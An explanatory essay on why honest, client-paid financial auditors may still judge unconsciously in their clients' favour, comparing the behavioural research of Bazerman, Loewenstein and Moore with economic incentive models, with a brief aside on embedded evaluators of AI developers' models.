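# Unconscious bias and motivated reasoning among well-intentioned auditors

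## How a client-paid audit works and where bias can enter

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts. The company's managers prepare those accounts and often have reasons to make them look good, since their own pay may depend on the figures. Investors and lenders cannot go through the books themselves, so they rely on the auditor's opinion. Yet the company being audited (the client) ordinarily chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. An audit on these terms is called a client-paid audit.

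A familiar worry about client-paid audits is corruption, in which an auditor knows the accounts are wrong but signs anyway to keep the fee. In 1997, Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein raised a different worry in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They argued that even an honest auditor cannot judge a paying client impartially, because self-interest affects how the auditor interprets the evidence before reaching a conclusion to report. This is the behavioural view. On the economic view, auditors respond to incentives, so a valuable reputation and the threat of lawsuits can keep them honest. Many audit researchers hold that the bias is real but that its strength depends on conditions which firms and regulators can change. All of them want impartial judgement, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on who hired the auditor.

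### What the auditor signs

Congress made audits compulsory for publicly traded US companies in the 1930s, after the stock market crash of 1929 (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*). Auditors identify where error or fraud could have distorted the accounts, examine samples of the evidence there rather than every transaction, and assess the accounting methods and estimates that the managers chose.

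Companies hope for an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the standard for this opinion in *AS 3101*. Under that standard, the auditor writes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows, in line with the applicable accounting rules.

An audit opinion offers weaker assurance than a newcomer might expect. Under the Supreme Court's test, which PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) repeats, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought that it significantly altered the total mix of information. Smaller errors can remain in the accounts. Under PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out auditors' general duties, the auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. A company with fairly presented accounts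 can still go bankrupt, although the auditor must add a paragraph to the report if there is substantial doubt about the company's ability to stay in business.

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has other options. A qualified opinion, under PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), means the accounts are fair except for the effects of a particular matter. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. An auditor who could not obtain enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

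The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, but prospective shareholders, banks, underwriters, regulators and businesses that sell on credit also read it. The auditor has a duty to these outsiders. In 1984 the US Supreme Court called this duty a "public watchdog" function that requires total independence from the client, and the PCAOB now describes an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond the auditor's relationship with the company's managers and audit committee.

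### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

When Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein wrote, managers hired and paid the auditor who checked their accounts, and could dismiss that auditor at will. Formally, this is no longer true of US listed companies. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, implemented part of it through its *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). The company still pays the auditor, but its audit committee now appoints the auditor, sets the fee, oversees the work and decides whether to keep the firm on. The committee's members are directors who may take no consulting or advisory fee from the company beyond their pay as directors.

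It is less clear how far practice has followed. The American Accounting Association summarises interviews with 21 US partners at the four largest audit firms, who had almost 27 years of experience on average. They generally thought audit committees were more diligent and independent than in earlier eras, but that the chief executive or finance chief still often had the most actual influence over hiring and firing auditors. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2015), in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence*, likewise found that managers appeared to keep significant influence at companies that chose one of those four firms.

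Dhaliwal's group then tested whether audits were worse where managers had influenced the choice of auditor. They compared how readily auditors warned that a company might fail, how often companies just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and how large the companies' unusual accounting adjustments were. They found no consistent difference, which counts against the idea that managers' influence over the appointment by itself makes audits worse. The study does not show how client-paid audits compare with other kinds, because every company in the sample paid its own auditor.

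Moore and colleagues cite research in which companies became more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm can absorb the loss of one client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend heavily on that account.

### One contract, several defensible answers

Suppose a builder agrees to put up a bridge for $100 million over three years and has spent $36 million by the end of the first. A common way to calculate the revenue earned so far is to work out what share of the total expected cost the builder has spent, and to record the same share of the price as revenue. The price is in the contract and the $36 million is in the ledger, but the total cost has to be forecast, because it depends on steel prices, the weather and what the crew finds when it digs the foundations.

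| Forecast of total cost | Share of work done | Revenue so far | Profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72 million | 50% | $50 million | $14 million |
| $80 million | 45% | $45 million | $9 million |
| $90 million | 40% | $40 million | $4 million |
| $96 million | 37.5% | $37.5 million | $1.5 million |

Raising the cost forecast from $80 million to $90 million cuts the first year's profit by more than half, yet two competent people could honestly disagree by that much. This is ambiguity, meaning that the evidence or the standard allows more than one defensible conclusion. Accounting rules cannot remove it here because nobody will know the true cost for another two years.

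Now suppose the auditor considers any estimate from $80 million to $96 million reasonable and thinks the evidence best supports $90 million. The builder has used $80 million. Under the PCAOB's standard for evaluating audit results, the difference between the two figures is ordinarily not a misstatement, so the auditor can sign. If the builder had used $72 million, the auditor would have to count an error, but would measure it from $80 million, the nearest reasonable figure. The error would be $5 million of revenue, rather than the $10 million that would result from using the auditor's own estimate of $90 million.

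As a safeguard, the auditor should ask whether managers are biased when a company's estimates are each reasonable but all lean towards higher profit. However, the auditor also decides where the reasonable range ends, so an auditor whose range has stretched down to $72 million will find nothing to correct in an estimate of that amount.

In all of this, the auditor starts from the builder's number. The rules also allow the auditor to develop an independent expectation, using some or all of the auditor's own methods, data and assumptions, and compare it with the company's figure. The regulator's staff describe this approach in PCAOB's *Audit Focus*. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors and found that they overwhelmingly verify the details of management's estimate instead. They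 can then fail to notice that the estimate as a whole is inconsistent with other company data or with conditions outside the company.

Griffith and colleagues argue that auditors defer to the client's figure because of habits that firms carried over from simpler accounts, standards and firm policies that stress verifying management's model, and the division of knowledge between auditors and specialists. They do not attribute this deference to the fee, so some of it would presumably remain even if someone other than the client paid for the audit.

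But the habit may also make it easier for self-interest to influence auditors. Moore and colleagues cite experiments by Diekmann and others in which people were more willing to go along with a proposal biased in their favour than to make one themselves. An auditor who approves or rejects the builder's $80 million is in that position. The client's figure is not always final. In one survey, reported in the accounting scholar James Martin's summary of later work by Bazerman's group, 67% of audit partners had negotiated the treatment of various items with at least half of their clients.

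### Deliberate misreporting and biased judgement

If the builder uses $72 million after all and the auditor signs, investors see the same clean opinion whether or not the auditor believes the figure is reasonable. An auditor who concluded that it was indefensible and signed anyway has deliberately misreported, by stating a conclusion they don't believe. Alternatively, the auditor may have read the engineers' reports, found the optimistic ones persuasive and the pessimistic ones weak, and become convinced that $72 million was reasonable. In that case the report matches the auditor's belief, but the belief itself has shifted.

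In MIT Sloan Management Review, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein criticised calls for auditor independence for considering only misreporting. These calls assumed that auditors form unbiased judgements and face temptation when reporting them. They quote the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which says that a member "shall not knowingly misrepresent facts". An auditor who sincerely believes the $72 million figure has not broken that rule. Moore and colleagues say that economic models of auditing start from a similar assumption, with researchers such as Rick Antle and Linda DeAngelo treating independence as a choice between an honest audit and collusion with the managers.

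Penalties seem better suited to deliberate misreporting than to unconscious bias. A fine or prison sentence can deter auditors who know they are committing an offence and weigh the punishment against the fee, but auditors whose reading of the evidence has shifted believe they are giving an ordinary clean opinion. Unconscious bias is also hard to prove. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would show knowing corruption, but Moore and colleagues point out that sincere auditors would never write one.

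Auditors must exercise due professional care, so a careless audit can breach the PCAOB's standards even if the auditor meant well. Fear of a penalty for carelessness might lead someone to look harder. Under the PCAOB's 2024 standard, auditors should also consider their own potential bias as well as management's. An article in the Journal of Accountancy offers similar advice, on the ground that professionals who can identify their unconscious biases are better able to counteract them.

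An auditor's signature looks the same whether the auditor is unconsciously biased or deliberately misreporting, so researchers need another way to tell the two apart. One way is to ask people for a confidential estimate of what they believe and pay them for accuracy. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared private judgements like these with public statements.

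### Motivated reasoning and its limit

Motivated reasoning is one way an honest person's reading of the evidence could shift without the person noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but in the debate about auditors the term means only weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has a reason to want.

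Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and search their memory for facts and rules that support it. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits study. The successes are real, but the person doesn't realize that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, and might even have led to the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists.

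People can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it, and strong contrary arguments often force them to give it up. The bridge builder's auditor can justify a figure of $80 million by citing a mild winter and a confident site engineer, but can't justify $40 million when the builder has already spent $36 million and half the piers are missing. Motivated reasoning therefore needs ambiguity, which is common in audits. The PCAOB expects most audits to involve at least one "critical audit matter", a material item that called for especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement.

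Kunda also reviewed studies of people with strong reasons to be right. They generally think more carefully and are less prone to several common errors, though not all. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, accountability (the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to a particular audience) reduced bias only when people learned of it before they saw the evidence. If this carries over to auditing, expecting a review from the first day should reduce an auditor's bias more than thinking of a penalty only when signing. But an auditor with a client to keep also has a reason to prefer one answer to another, which the people in these accuracy studies did not.

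Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge as true or fair what benefits oneself or one's side. Motivated reasoning can produce this bias when people want to reach a conclusion that benefits them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information, which is close to the mechanism Kunda described.

However, a judgement that favours the client does not prove that the auditor wanted to reach it. Critics of this research argued in the 1970s that conclusions that look self-serving may be the plausible ones, given what people already believe. An auditor who has found a builder's forecasts sound for five years has a decent reason to trust the sixth year's, regardless of the fee. Kunda replied that motives act through ordinary thinking, by affecting which beliefs and rules come to mind. This makes the theory more credible,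 but it also makes the bias harder to identify in the records of real audits, because auditors usually become more dependent on a client as they gain experience of it.

### The same question inside AI developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, with access close to that of its staff, and who may report on whether a new model is dangerous or whether its safeguards hold. The developer chooses which evaluators to admit and may have redaction rights, an agreed power to remove information from the published report. Some evaluators take no fee, which removes the most obvious motive to favor the developer. They still need the developer's consent to keep working there, and they spend their days among the people whose work they assess. The evidence about a model's safety, like the builder's forecast of costs, can also support more than one defensible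 reading.

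## The behavioural view: honest auditors cannot stay impartial while clients pay them

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein did not think that auditors were crooks. In MIT Sloan Management Review they wrote that audit failures very rarely come from deliberate collusion with a client, and that the ordinary relationship between auditor and client is enough to cause them. Their argument, in its strongest form, goes like this:

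1. The client chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor, so the auditor gains from a favourable conclusion and loses from an unfavourable one.
2. People who gain from a conclusion weigh the evidence in its favour. They do not intend this or notice it, and it continues when they try to be fair.
3. The evidence and standards in an audit often allow more than one defensible conclusion, so there is room for the bias to operate.
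4. Appeals to conscience and threats of punishment work on people who know they are misreporting. They do not work on a bias that the auditor cannot see.

Conclusion: an honest auditor cannot judge a paying client impartially.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The three authors wrote that bias typically enters "at the stage of making judgments, not of reporting on them", though they allowed for some deliberate misreporting. They relied mainly on experiments with a simulated lawsuit, in which people playing opposite sides read the same file but predicted different awards from the judge.

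They thought the stake in the first premise was growing. Audit firms used to bill a junior auditor's time at about four times its cost. By 1997 they often charged less than twice the cost, and sometimes less than cost when trying to win a client from a rival. A firm that takes on a client at a loss has to keep it for several years to make the money back. Firms often "retired" partners who brought in too little revenue. Many audit clients also bought consulting services that earned the firm far more than the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since banned much of that consulting, though not tax work.

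The auditor's stake is in future business. Don Kleinmuntz, a researcher on judgement and decision making, made this point to the SEC in 2000 in *Summary of Intended Public Testimony*. The profession's rules forbid fees that depend on the result, so an auditor collects this year's fee whatever opinion it gives. Kleinmuntz disclosed that three large audit firms and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had retained him as a consultant.

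### Five conditions that make the bias worse

In Kate Berry's interview *Unconscious Bias Not Corruption Causes Bad Audits*, Don Moore, who worked with Bazerman and Loewenstein on the later versions of the argument, gave a simple example of a question auditors face. If a customer will pay in instalments, when should the company count the revenue from the sale?

Ruth, a hypothetical auditor, has a client that sells ovens to restaurants. The restaurants pay over two years, and some will close before they finish paying. This year the client sold $100 million of ovens on these terms, and it must deduct the payments it doesn't expect to receive. Its managers forecast a loss of 4%. Records from the last two years, when restaurants did well, support that figure, but records from the last recession point to 8%. An auditor with nothing at stake would settle on 6% and accept anything from 5% to 8%.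 Each percentage point reduces profit by $1 million. The company's profit before the deduction is $10 million, so the managers' forecast would leave $6 million, while the impartial auditor's best estimate would leave $4 million.

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein listed five features of auditing that aggravate self-serving bias, and Ruth meets all of them in this one item.

If 4% is too low, some investors will pay too much for the company's shares, but Ruth cannot know which ones. They are statistical victims, people whom a decision will harm but whom nobody can identify in advance. People worry much less about harming statistical victims than about harming someone they know. Ruth knows the finance director well, and knows that a lower profit will cost him his bonus.

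The consequences also arrive at different times. If Ruth objects, the argument starts this afternoon, and she may lose the finance director's friendship and eventually the account. The restaurants will default over the next two years, and any lawsuit will come later still. The 1997 paper predicted that auditors would play down these delayed harms. Ordinary discounting would not produce a large effect, since at 5% a year a harm two years away still keeps about 91% of its weight. That prediction therefore depends on something more like present bias, in which people give immediate consequences extra weight over all later ones, on top of ordinary discounting.

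Ruth has audited this company for six years. Each quarter a few more restaurants have paid late, but no single quarter looked alarming. Auditors in an ongoing relationship like this one may get used to small imperfections without realising it.

Accounting standards are often flexible. Here Ruth must decide how much weight to give the good years and the recession, and she can defend several answers.

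Finally, people are good at rationalising. Ruth writes in her file that the recession was exceptional, which is true. If an investor had hired her to examine the same records, she might have written, just as truthfully, that the last two years were exceptional. She settles on 5% as her best estimate, treats 4% as the bottom of the reasonable range, and signs. She has not lied or hidden anything, but she has accepted a figure that she would have rejected if someone else had hired her.

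Of the five conditions, statistical victims and delayed harm make pleasing the client more attractive, but they would tempt a dishonest auditor just as much as an honest one. Flexible standards and rationalisation explain how Ruth can give in to that temptation and still believe what she signs.

### Ambiguity, attachment and approval

Bazerman and Loewenstein returned to the argument in 2002, a few months after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Martin's summary, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, their Harvard Business Review article with Moore, sorted the causes of bias into two groups. Ambiguity, attachment and approval are structural features of auditing that let bias in. Familiarity, discounting and escalation are habits of mind that strengthen it.

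To show how ambiguous accounting is, they cited a survey in which Money magazine sent one hypothetical tax return to between 30 and 50 tax professionals every year and got a wide range of answers. The range is evidence of ambiguity, but not of which way a professional would lean with a real client to please. They also cited research in which very little ambiguity was enough to produce biased judgements, and concluded that stricter accounting standards would probably not help much. If they are right, the third premise is easy to satisfy. Tighter rules might narrow Ruth's range from 4%–8% to 5%–7%, but bias could still affect which figure she chose within it.

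Attachment covers the auditor's business reasons for staying close to the client, namely the fear of being dismissed after a critical report and the hope that the audit will lead to other work.

Approval refers to the auditor's task of endorsing someone else's figure. Endorsing a slanted figure is easier than proposing one, as with the bridge builder's forecast. Ruth only had to decide that the managers' 4% was not unreasonable.

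Familiarity means personally knowing and identifying with the people being audited. Discounting repeats the 1997 point about delayed harm. The main addition was escalation, the argument that small errors which begin as unconscious bias can grow into conscious corruption. In 1997 Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein had mostly treated unconscious bias and conscious corruption as alternatives.

### Why self-interest may reach the judgement first

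An auditor can know and care about her duty to investors and still not correct for the client's influence. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, offered an explanation based on a common distinction in psychology between automatic and controlled thinking.

Automatic thinking is fast and effortless, and people can't switch it off or observe how it works. Vision is the standard example. Someone who opens their eyes in front of a chair sees it without deciding to and without knowing how the brain worked out its shape. Controlled thinking is slow, takes effort and goes step by step, as when someone compares the costs of two mortgages. People can usually explain afterwards how they did it.

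Moore and Loewenstein argue that when self-interest and professional duty conflict, self-interest tends to work automatically while duty needs deliberate thought. Ruth automatically wants Thursday's meeting with the finance director to go well, but she has to remind herself that there are investors who will never attend a meeting, and then work out how a 4% forecast would affect them.

Automatic thinking has two advantages over controlled thinking. It happens first, so controlled thinking has to override an existing reaction, and it also affects the controlled thinking that follows. Moore and Loewenstein draw on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says people ask "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. A person can answer both questions honestly, but the second sets a much higher standard of proof. Ruth can believe 4% because two years of records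 support it, and since nobody has announced a recession, she does not have to believe 8%.

Overriding the first reaction also takes attention. In an experiment that Moore and Loewenstein describe, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a two-digit or seven-digit number, then offered them cake or fruit salad. Those memorising the longer number were much less likely to choose the fruit. If the same happens in audits, Ruth will favour the client most in the weeks when she has the most files open.

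That "if" matters, because a decision about cake is very different from a judgement about bad debts. Moore and Loewenstein support the link to conflicts of interest with studies in which people took sides very easily. Belonging to a group in name only, or playing a role in a made-up negotiation with no money at stake, was enough to bias their view of the facts. These studies make it plausible that self-interest acts without effort, but they don't measure how often a trained auditor's sense of duty fails to counter it.

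Moore and Loewenstein also leave more room for impartiality than the 1997 article did. They do not think their account holds for all conflicts of interest, or for all people all of the time. They write that the main function of controlled thinking is probably to override automatic reactions. Since practice makes effortful tasks automatic, they suggest that professional training might eventually do the same for duty, though they admit that little is known about how to do this. If such training worked, an auditor would check the recession figures as readily as Ruth thinks of the finance director.

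### Moral seduction

The argument so far concerns one judgement in one year. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues extended it to longer periods. They described "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually without most professionals noticing.

In Ruth's second year with the oven loans, her firm might start doing the client's tax work. A former colleague might take a job in the client's finance department and seem to enjoy it. The partner above Ruth might mention that the office would like to grow the account. All of this would be lawful and ordinary, and Ruth could not name a day when the pressure became serious.

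Moore and colleagues pay particular attention to the people to whom an auditor must justify her decisions. Her client and her superiors are powerful, she sees them often, and she knows what they want to hear. When people expect to explain a decision to an audience like that, their attitudes tend to drift towards the audience's before they decide, and afterwards they look for reasons why they were right. Neither step has to be conscious. Accountability to such an audience can therefore increase bias. To encourage self-critical thinking, auditors should answer to people whose expertise and respect matter to them and whose opinions are hard to guess.

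This year the managers forecast a loss of 3.5%. A few more restaurants than expected have fallen behind on last year's loans, but the managers explain that most belonged to one badly run chain. Ruth compares 3.5% with the 4% she has already accepted, and the difference is small. If she rejected the new figure, she would also have to ask whether the old one had been too low. Admitting a mistake would certainly embarrass her now, while carrying on brings only a chance of something worse later. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people facing that kind of choice tended to gamble. She accepts the explanation about the chain. In the third year the forecast is 3%, and she compares it with 3.5%.

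An auditor seeing the loans for the first time would still want at least 5%. Ruth has moved two points below that in three steps, believing each time that her decision was reasonable. Her earlier decisions may also have changed how she sees herself. Moore and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Freedman and Fraser in which Californian homeowners who had agreed to put a small sign in their window were far more willing two weeks later to accept a large, ugly billboard in the yard. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the small favour had changed how people saw themselves.

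Moore and colleagues tell a darker version. Their auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year and ignores a slight breach in the second. In the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation of the accounting rules to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and by the fourth the auditor and client are engaged in a cover-up. Around the third year, the auditor goes from being honest but biased to knowingly misreporting. Moral seduction therefore explains how bias can lead to deliberate misreporting, but only the early part of the story supports the claim that honest auditors cannot stay impartial while clients pay them.

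No one knows how often any of this happens. Moore and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and their predictions for future research included that lapses are usually gradual. An audit professional told the SEC in 2000 that accounting frauds begin with "a few little tweaks" that nobody thinks are really wrong. That fits the pattern, but the remark was about companies, not their auditors.

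### Impossible, tilted or merely at risk

This work contains three claims, which need different amounts of evidence. The strongest is that an auditor paid by the client cannot judge impartially. The middle claim is that client-paid auditors favour the client on average, though a particular auditor may not do so on a particular item. The weakest is that payment by the client creates a risk of bias, which may be large or small.

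Bazerman, Loewenstein and their co-authors have made all three, sometimes in the same article. Bazerman and Loewenstein repeated the argument to the SEC in written testimony, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, and at a hearing in July 2000. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, without Loewenstein, later replied to a critic in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006).

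| Where | Wording | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan Management Review, opening argument | objectivity is "psychologically impossible" | Strong |
| MIT Sloan Management Review, summary printed under the title | auditors "may find it psychologically impossible" | Weak |
| MIT Sloan Management Review, end of the psychology section | judgements are "likely to be biased" | Middle |
| Bazerman and Loewenstein, written testimony | "impossible even among honest and well-intentioned auditors" | Strong |
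| SEC hearing, Loewenstein | "very likely that many audits are not impartial" | Middle |
| Moore and colleagues, 2006 | independence is "virtually impossible" | Just short of strong |
| Bazerman and colleagues, reply to a critic | the system "destroys the independence of audits" | Strong |

At the hearing, Commissioner Carey objected to the idea that there was no such thing as an independent audit. Loewenstein replied that he would not put it that way. A moment later he added that the statement sounded extreme but was not far from what he thought.

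The experiments behind the second premise cannot establish the strong claim, because they compare groups. Suppose ten auditors read Ruth's file. With no client to please, all ten would settle on 6% and accept nothing below 5%. When the oven company hires them, their average estimate falls to 5.5%. All ten may have moved to 5.5%, but the average would be the same if five had dropped to 5% and the other five had remained impartial and stayed at 6%.

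The two cases also show that a bias affecting every auditor can change fewer audit opinions than one affecting only half of them. Suppose each auditor's lowest acceptable figure falls by as much as their best estimate does. In the first case, the five whose estimates moved will now accept the managers' 4%, and the other five will still reject it. In the second case every auditor is biased, but none will accept less than 4.5%, so they all still reject the managers' figure.

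Bazerman gave the SEC an analogy with the same gap. Index funds, which track the market, outperform three-quarters of mutual funds, yet most fund managers sincerely believe they will beat the market. He attributed this to bias, not lying. The comparison shows how an observer can know that a profession is overoptimistic without knowing which members are wrong. But a quarter of the managers do turn out to be right, so the analogy supports the claim that the profession is biased overall, but not that every member is.

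The 1997 paper also calls audit failures "inevitable", which is easier to defend. If bias caused a failure in only one audit in a thousand, and failures were independent of one another, the chance of 5,000 audits without a failure would be less than 1%. Failures can therefore be inevitable across a market even if nearly every audit is sound.

The real cases cited for this view are not good examples of unconscious bias either. The 1997 article opens with Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain whose auditors at Coopers & Lybrand missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years. Investors argued that the partner in charge was eager for business after the firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing, and had begun selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. The case is good evidence that an auditor can have a strong motive. But Phar-Mor's managers were inflating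 the inventory, and a jury found the audit firm liable for fraud, so it is hard to use the case as an example of an honest person reading ambiguous evidence. The written testimony to the SEC begins with partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers who held investments in companies that the firm audited. Bazerman and Loewenstein themselves point out that the rule against this was clear, so it is also a poor example of how honest people handle ambiguity.

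Kleinmuntz agreed that auditors can bias their opinions without knowing it, but denied that the bias must survive until the firm issues its report. Participants in the lawsuit experiments read 27 pages and usually had less than $10 at stake. An audit lasts weeks or months, other people review the work, and later evidence exposes early mistakes. In Ruth's case, the restaurants from the first year have either paid or defaulted by the end of the third, so she could compare her 4% with what happened.

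This is a fair objection to any argument that goes straight from one person's judgement to the firm's opinion. Its strength depends on whether the people and facts that could correct Ruth are free of the influence that affected her. The reviewing partner works for the same firm and may want to keep the same client. Ruth will learn from the defaults only if she does not blame them on one badly run chain. Moore and colleagues describe how Arthur Andersen's top management overruled an internal standards group's recommendations about the Enron account. The group's members were paid by the same client-funded firm and still resisted the accounting, which is evidence against the strong claim. However, their resistance did not change the result, which weakens Kleinmuntz's reassurance.

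The evidence for this view includes other exceptions. In the lawsuit experiments, people who read the file before learning which side they were on showed much less bias. Auditors know from the start who hired them, so they don't have this protection, but the result does mean that the size of the bias depends on conditions. Moore and Loewenstein recount how Arthur Andersen himself, early in his career, told a large client that he would not approve its inflated profits for all the money in Chicago. The client had misclassified expenses, which was a clear error, so the story doesn't show that he would have been impartial about a borderline case. In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, professional auditors approved doubtful accounting 29% of the time when the company had hired them and 21% when an investor had, so they rejected most of it either way.

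Together, the premises support the middle claim. If auditors gain from pleasing the client, if people favour what benefits them without noticing, and if audits leave room for this bias, then client-paid auditors should favour their clients on average. The premises do not establish how strong the bias is or how often it changes an audit opinion. Moore and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that there was only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The strong claim also requires that no honest auditor ever fully corrects for the bias, which Moore and Loewenstein's account of controlled thinking contradicts.

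A version of the strong claim is still defensible. Impartial audits may be common under this system, but nobody can prove that a particular audit is impartial. Loewenstein came close to this claim at the SEC when he said that nobody can determine which audits are impartial and which are biased. If he is right, neither the auditor nor an investor reading a clean opinion can know whether it would have been the same had someone else hired the auditor.

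When the accounting researcher Mark Nelson urged more data collection before any overhaul, Bazerman and colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than changing the system. Their argument weighs the harm of reforming needlessly against the harm of failing to reform when it is needed. A systematic bias could be enough to justify reform if the bias is large and reform is affordable.

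## The economic view: auditors respond to incentives, so incentives can keep them honest

Economists who study auditing usually assume that the auditor can see the truth. In their version of the oven company's audit, Ruth has read the recession records and knows that a 4% loss forecast is too low. She compares what she would lose by objecting with what she would lose by signing, and picks the smaller loss. If investors, courts and audit firms can make her lose more by signing than by objecting, she will object, even though the client pays her.

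On this view, the fee is only one incentive among many. At the SEC's *Hearing on Auditor Independence* (2000), the accounting professor Rick Antle called auditors' incentives a "joint product" of reputation, competition, regulation, professional discipline and the law. He thought it was logically impossible to isolate one feature of this mixture and call it independence. An economist therefore considers whether all the incentives together favour an honest report, which can't be determined just by knowing who pays the auditor.

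### Antle's model of the owner, the manager and the auditor

*Auditor Independence* (Antle, 1984) treats the auditor as an agent in the economic sense, someone hired to act for another person but with interests of their own. An owner relies on a manager to run the company and on an auditor to check the manager's report. The owner cannot watch either of them work, so either could shirk or lie undetected, a problem economists call moral hazard. The owner's main tool is the pay contract, which can tie pay to what the manager and auditor report.

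The owner wants a contract under which the manager and the auditor each do best to report honestly if the other does. Such a contract can still fail. Suppose the owner cuts both people's pay whenever their reports disagree. The auditor then does best to match the manager's report, whether it gives the true profit of $4 million or an inflated $6 million. Both outcomes are stable, but a manager whose bonus grows with reported profit prefers the inflated one, and the two could settle on it without a bribe.

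*Maintaining Auditor Independence* describes a simple mechanism that prevents the manager and auditor in Antle's model from colluding. It works as long as neither chooses an option that is worse for them whatever the other does, and each assumes the same of the other. A contract can make honesty the auditor's better choice whatever the manager reports, and a manager who realises this has nothing to gain from lying. The mechanism costs the owner almost no more than the best contract available if collusion were not a threat. According to the paper, this strengthens the case that real institutions, such as the courts, can keep auditors independent.

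In the model, however, the owner designs the auditor's incentives. The shareholders of a large company do not negotiate the auditor's contract, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. When the client pays for the audit, the incentive to be honest therefore has to come from what happens to the auditor afterwards.

### When an honest report pays

A simple rule captures the choice. Suppose Ruth's firm expects to earn a future profit of V from the oven company if it keeps the account, and an unfavourable report would lose the account with probability q. Honesty then costs the firm q × V on average. If the firm signs a wrongly favourable report instead, someone will expose it with probability p, and the firm will then lose L. That makes the average cost of signing p × L. Honesty pays when:

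p × L > q × V

Exposure takes time, so the firm should discount the penalty. If exposure comes after t years and the discount rate is r, honesty pays when:

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t > q × V

Suppose the account is worth $2 million in future profit and the firm has a 50% chance of losing it by objecting. Objecting therefore costs the firm $1 million on average. Suppose also that a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and that discovery would come after four years and cost the firm $50 million. The expected penalty for signing is $2.5 million, or about $2.06 million when discounted at 5% a year ($2.5 million ÷ 1.05^4). This is more than the expected cost of objecting, so the firm should object, even though a false report has a 95% chance of going undiscovered.

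The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $2.06 million | Yes |
| Exposure takes ten years | $1 million | $1.53 million | Yes |
| Chance of exposure is 2% | $1 million | $0.82 million | No |
| Loss if exposed is $20 million | $1 million | $0.82 million | No |
| Client is worth $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.06 million | No |

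Ordinary discounting makes little difference. The expected penalty would fall below $1 million only if exposure took almost 19 years. The result depends much more on the chance of exposure, the size of the loss and the value of the client.

L includes both liability and reputation, since a firm that is caught may have to pay damages and may lose future profits from its other clients. V, the reason to give in, is the future profit from the oven company. A firm that wins a client by charging less than cost has a larger V to protect. Inspections and whistleblowers raise p.

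Strictly, p should be the amount by which a false report raises the chance of a loss. Gies College of Business (2025) points out that people can sue auditors who followed every standard, for instance when a good audit missed a fraud. If an honest audit of the oven company carried a 3% chance of the same $50 million loss, a false report would add only two percentage points. The expected extra penalty would be $0.82 million, so signing the false report would be profitable. Lawsuits therefore encourage honesty only to the extent that courts can tell good audits from bad ones.

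### Why a firm with many clients should protect its name

The example assumed a large L. Antle, Paul Griffin, David Teece and Oliver Williamson gave reasons for that assumption in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (1997), a report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade body. They argued that, by threatening to leave, a client can gain power over an auditor who has no other clients. A firm with many clients is in a stronger position, because compromising its independence for one of them puts its income from all of them at risk.

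Suppose Ruth's firm has 400 clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. If an exposed false report drove away 5% of the other clients, the firm would lose about $40 million. Another $10 million in damages would bring the loss to $50 million, the value of L in the example. A firm with only 20 such clients would lose about $1.9 million of other business. With the same damages, its expected penalty would be about $0.49 million, less than half the cost of honesty. With the same client and the same false figure, honesty is therefore the more profitable choice only for the large firm. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treated the spread of fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good audits.

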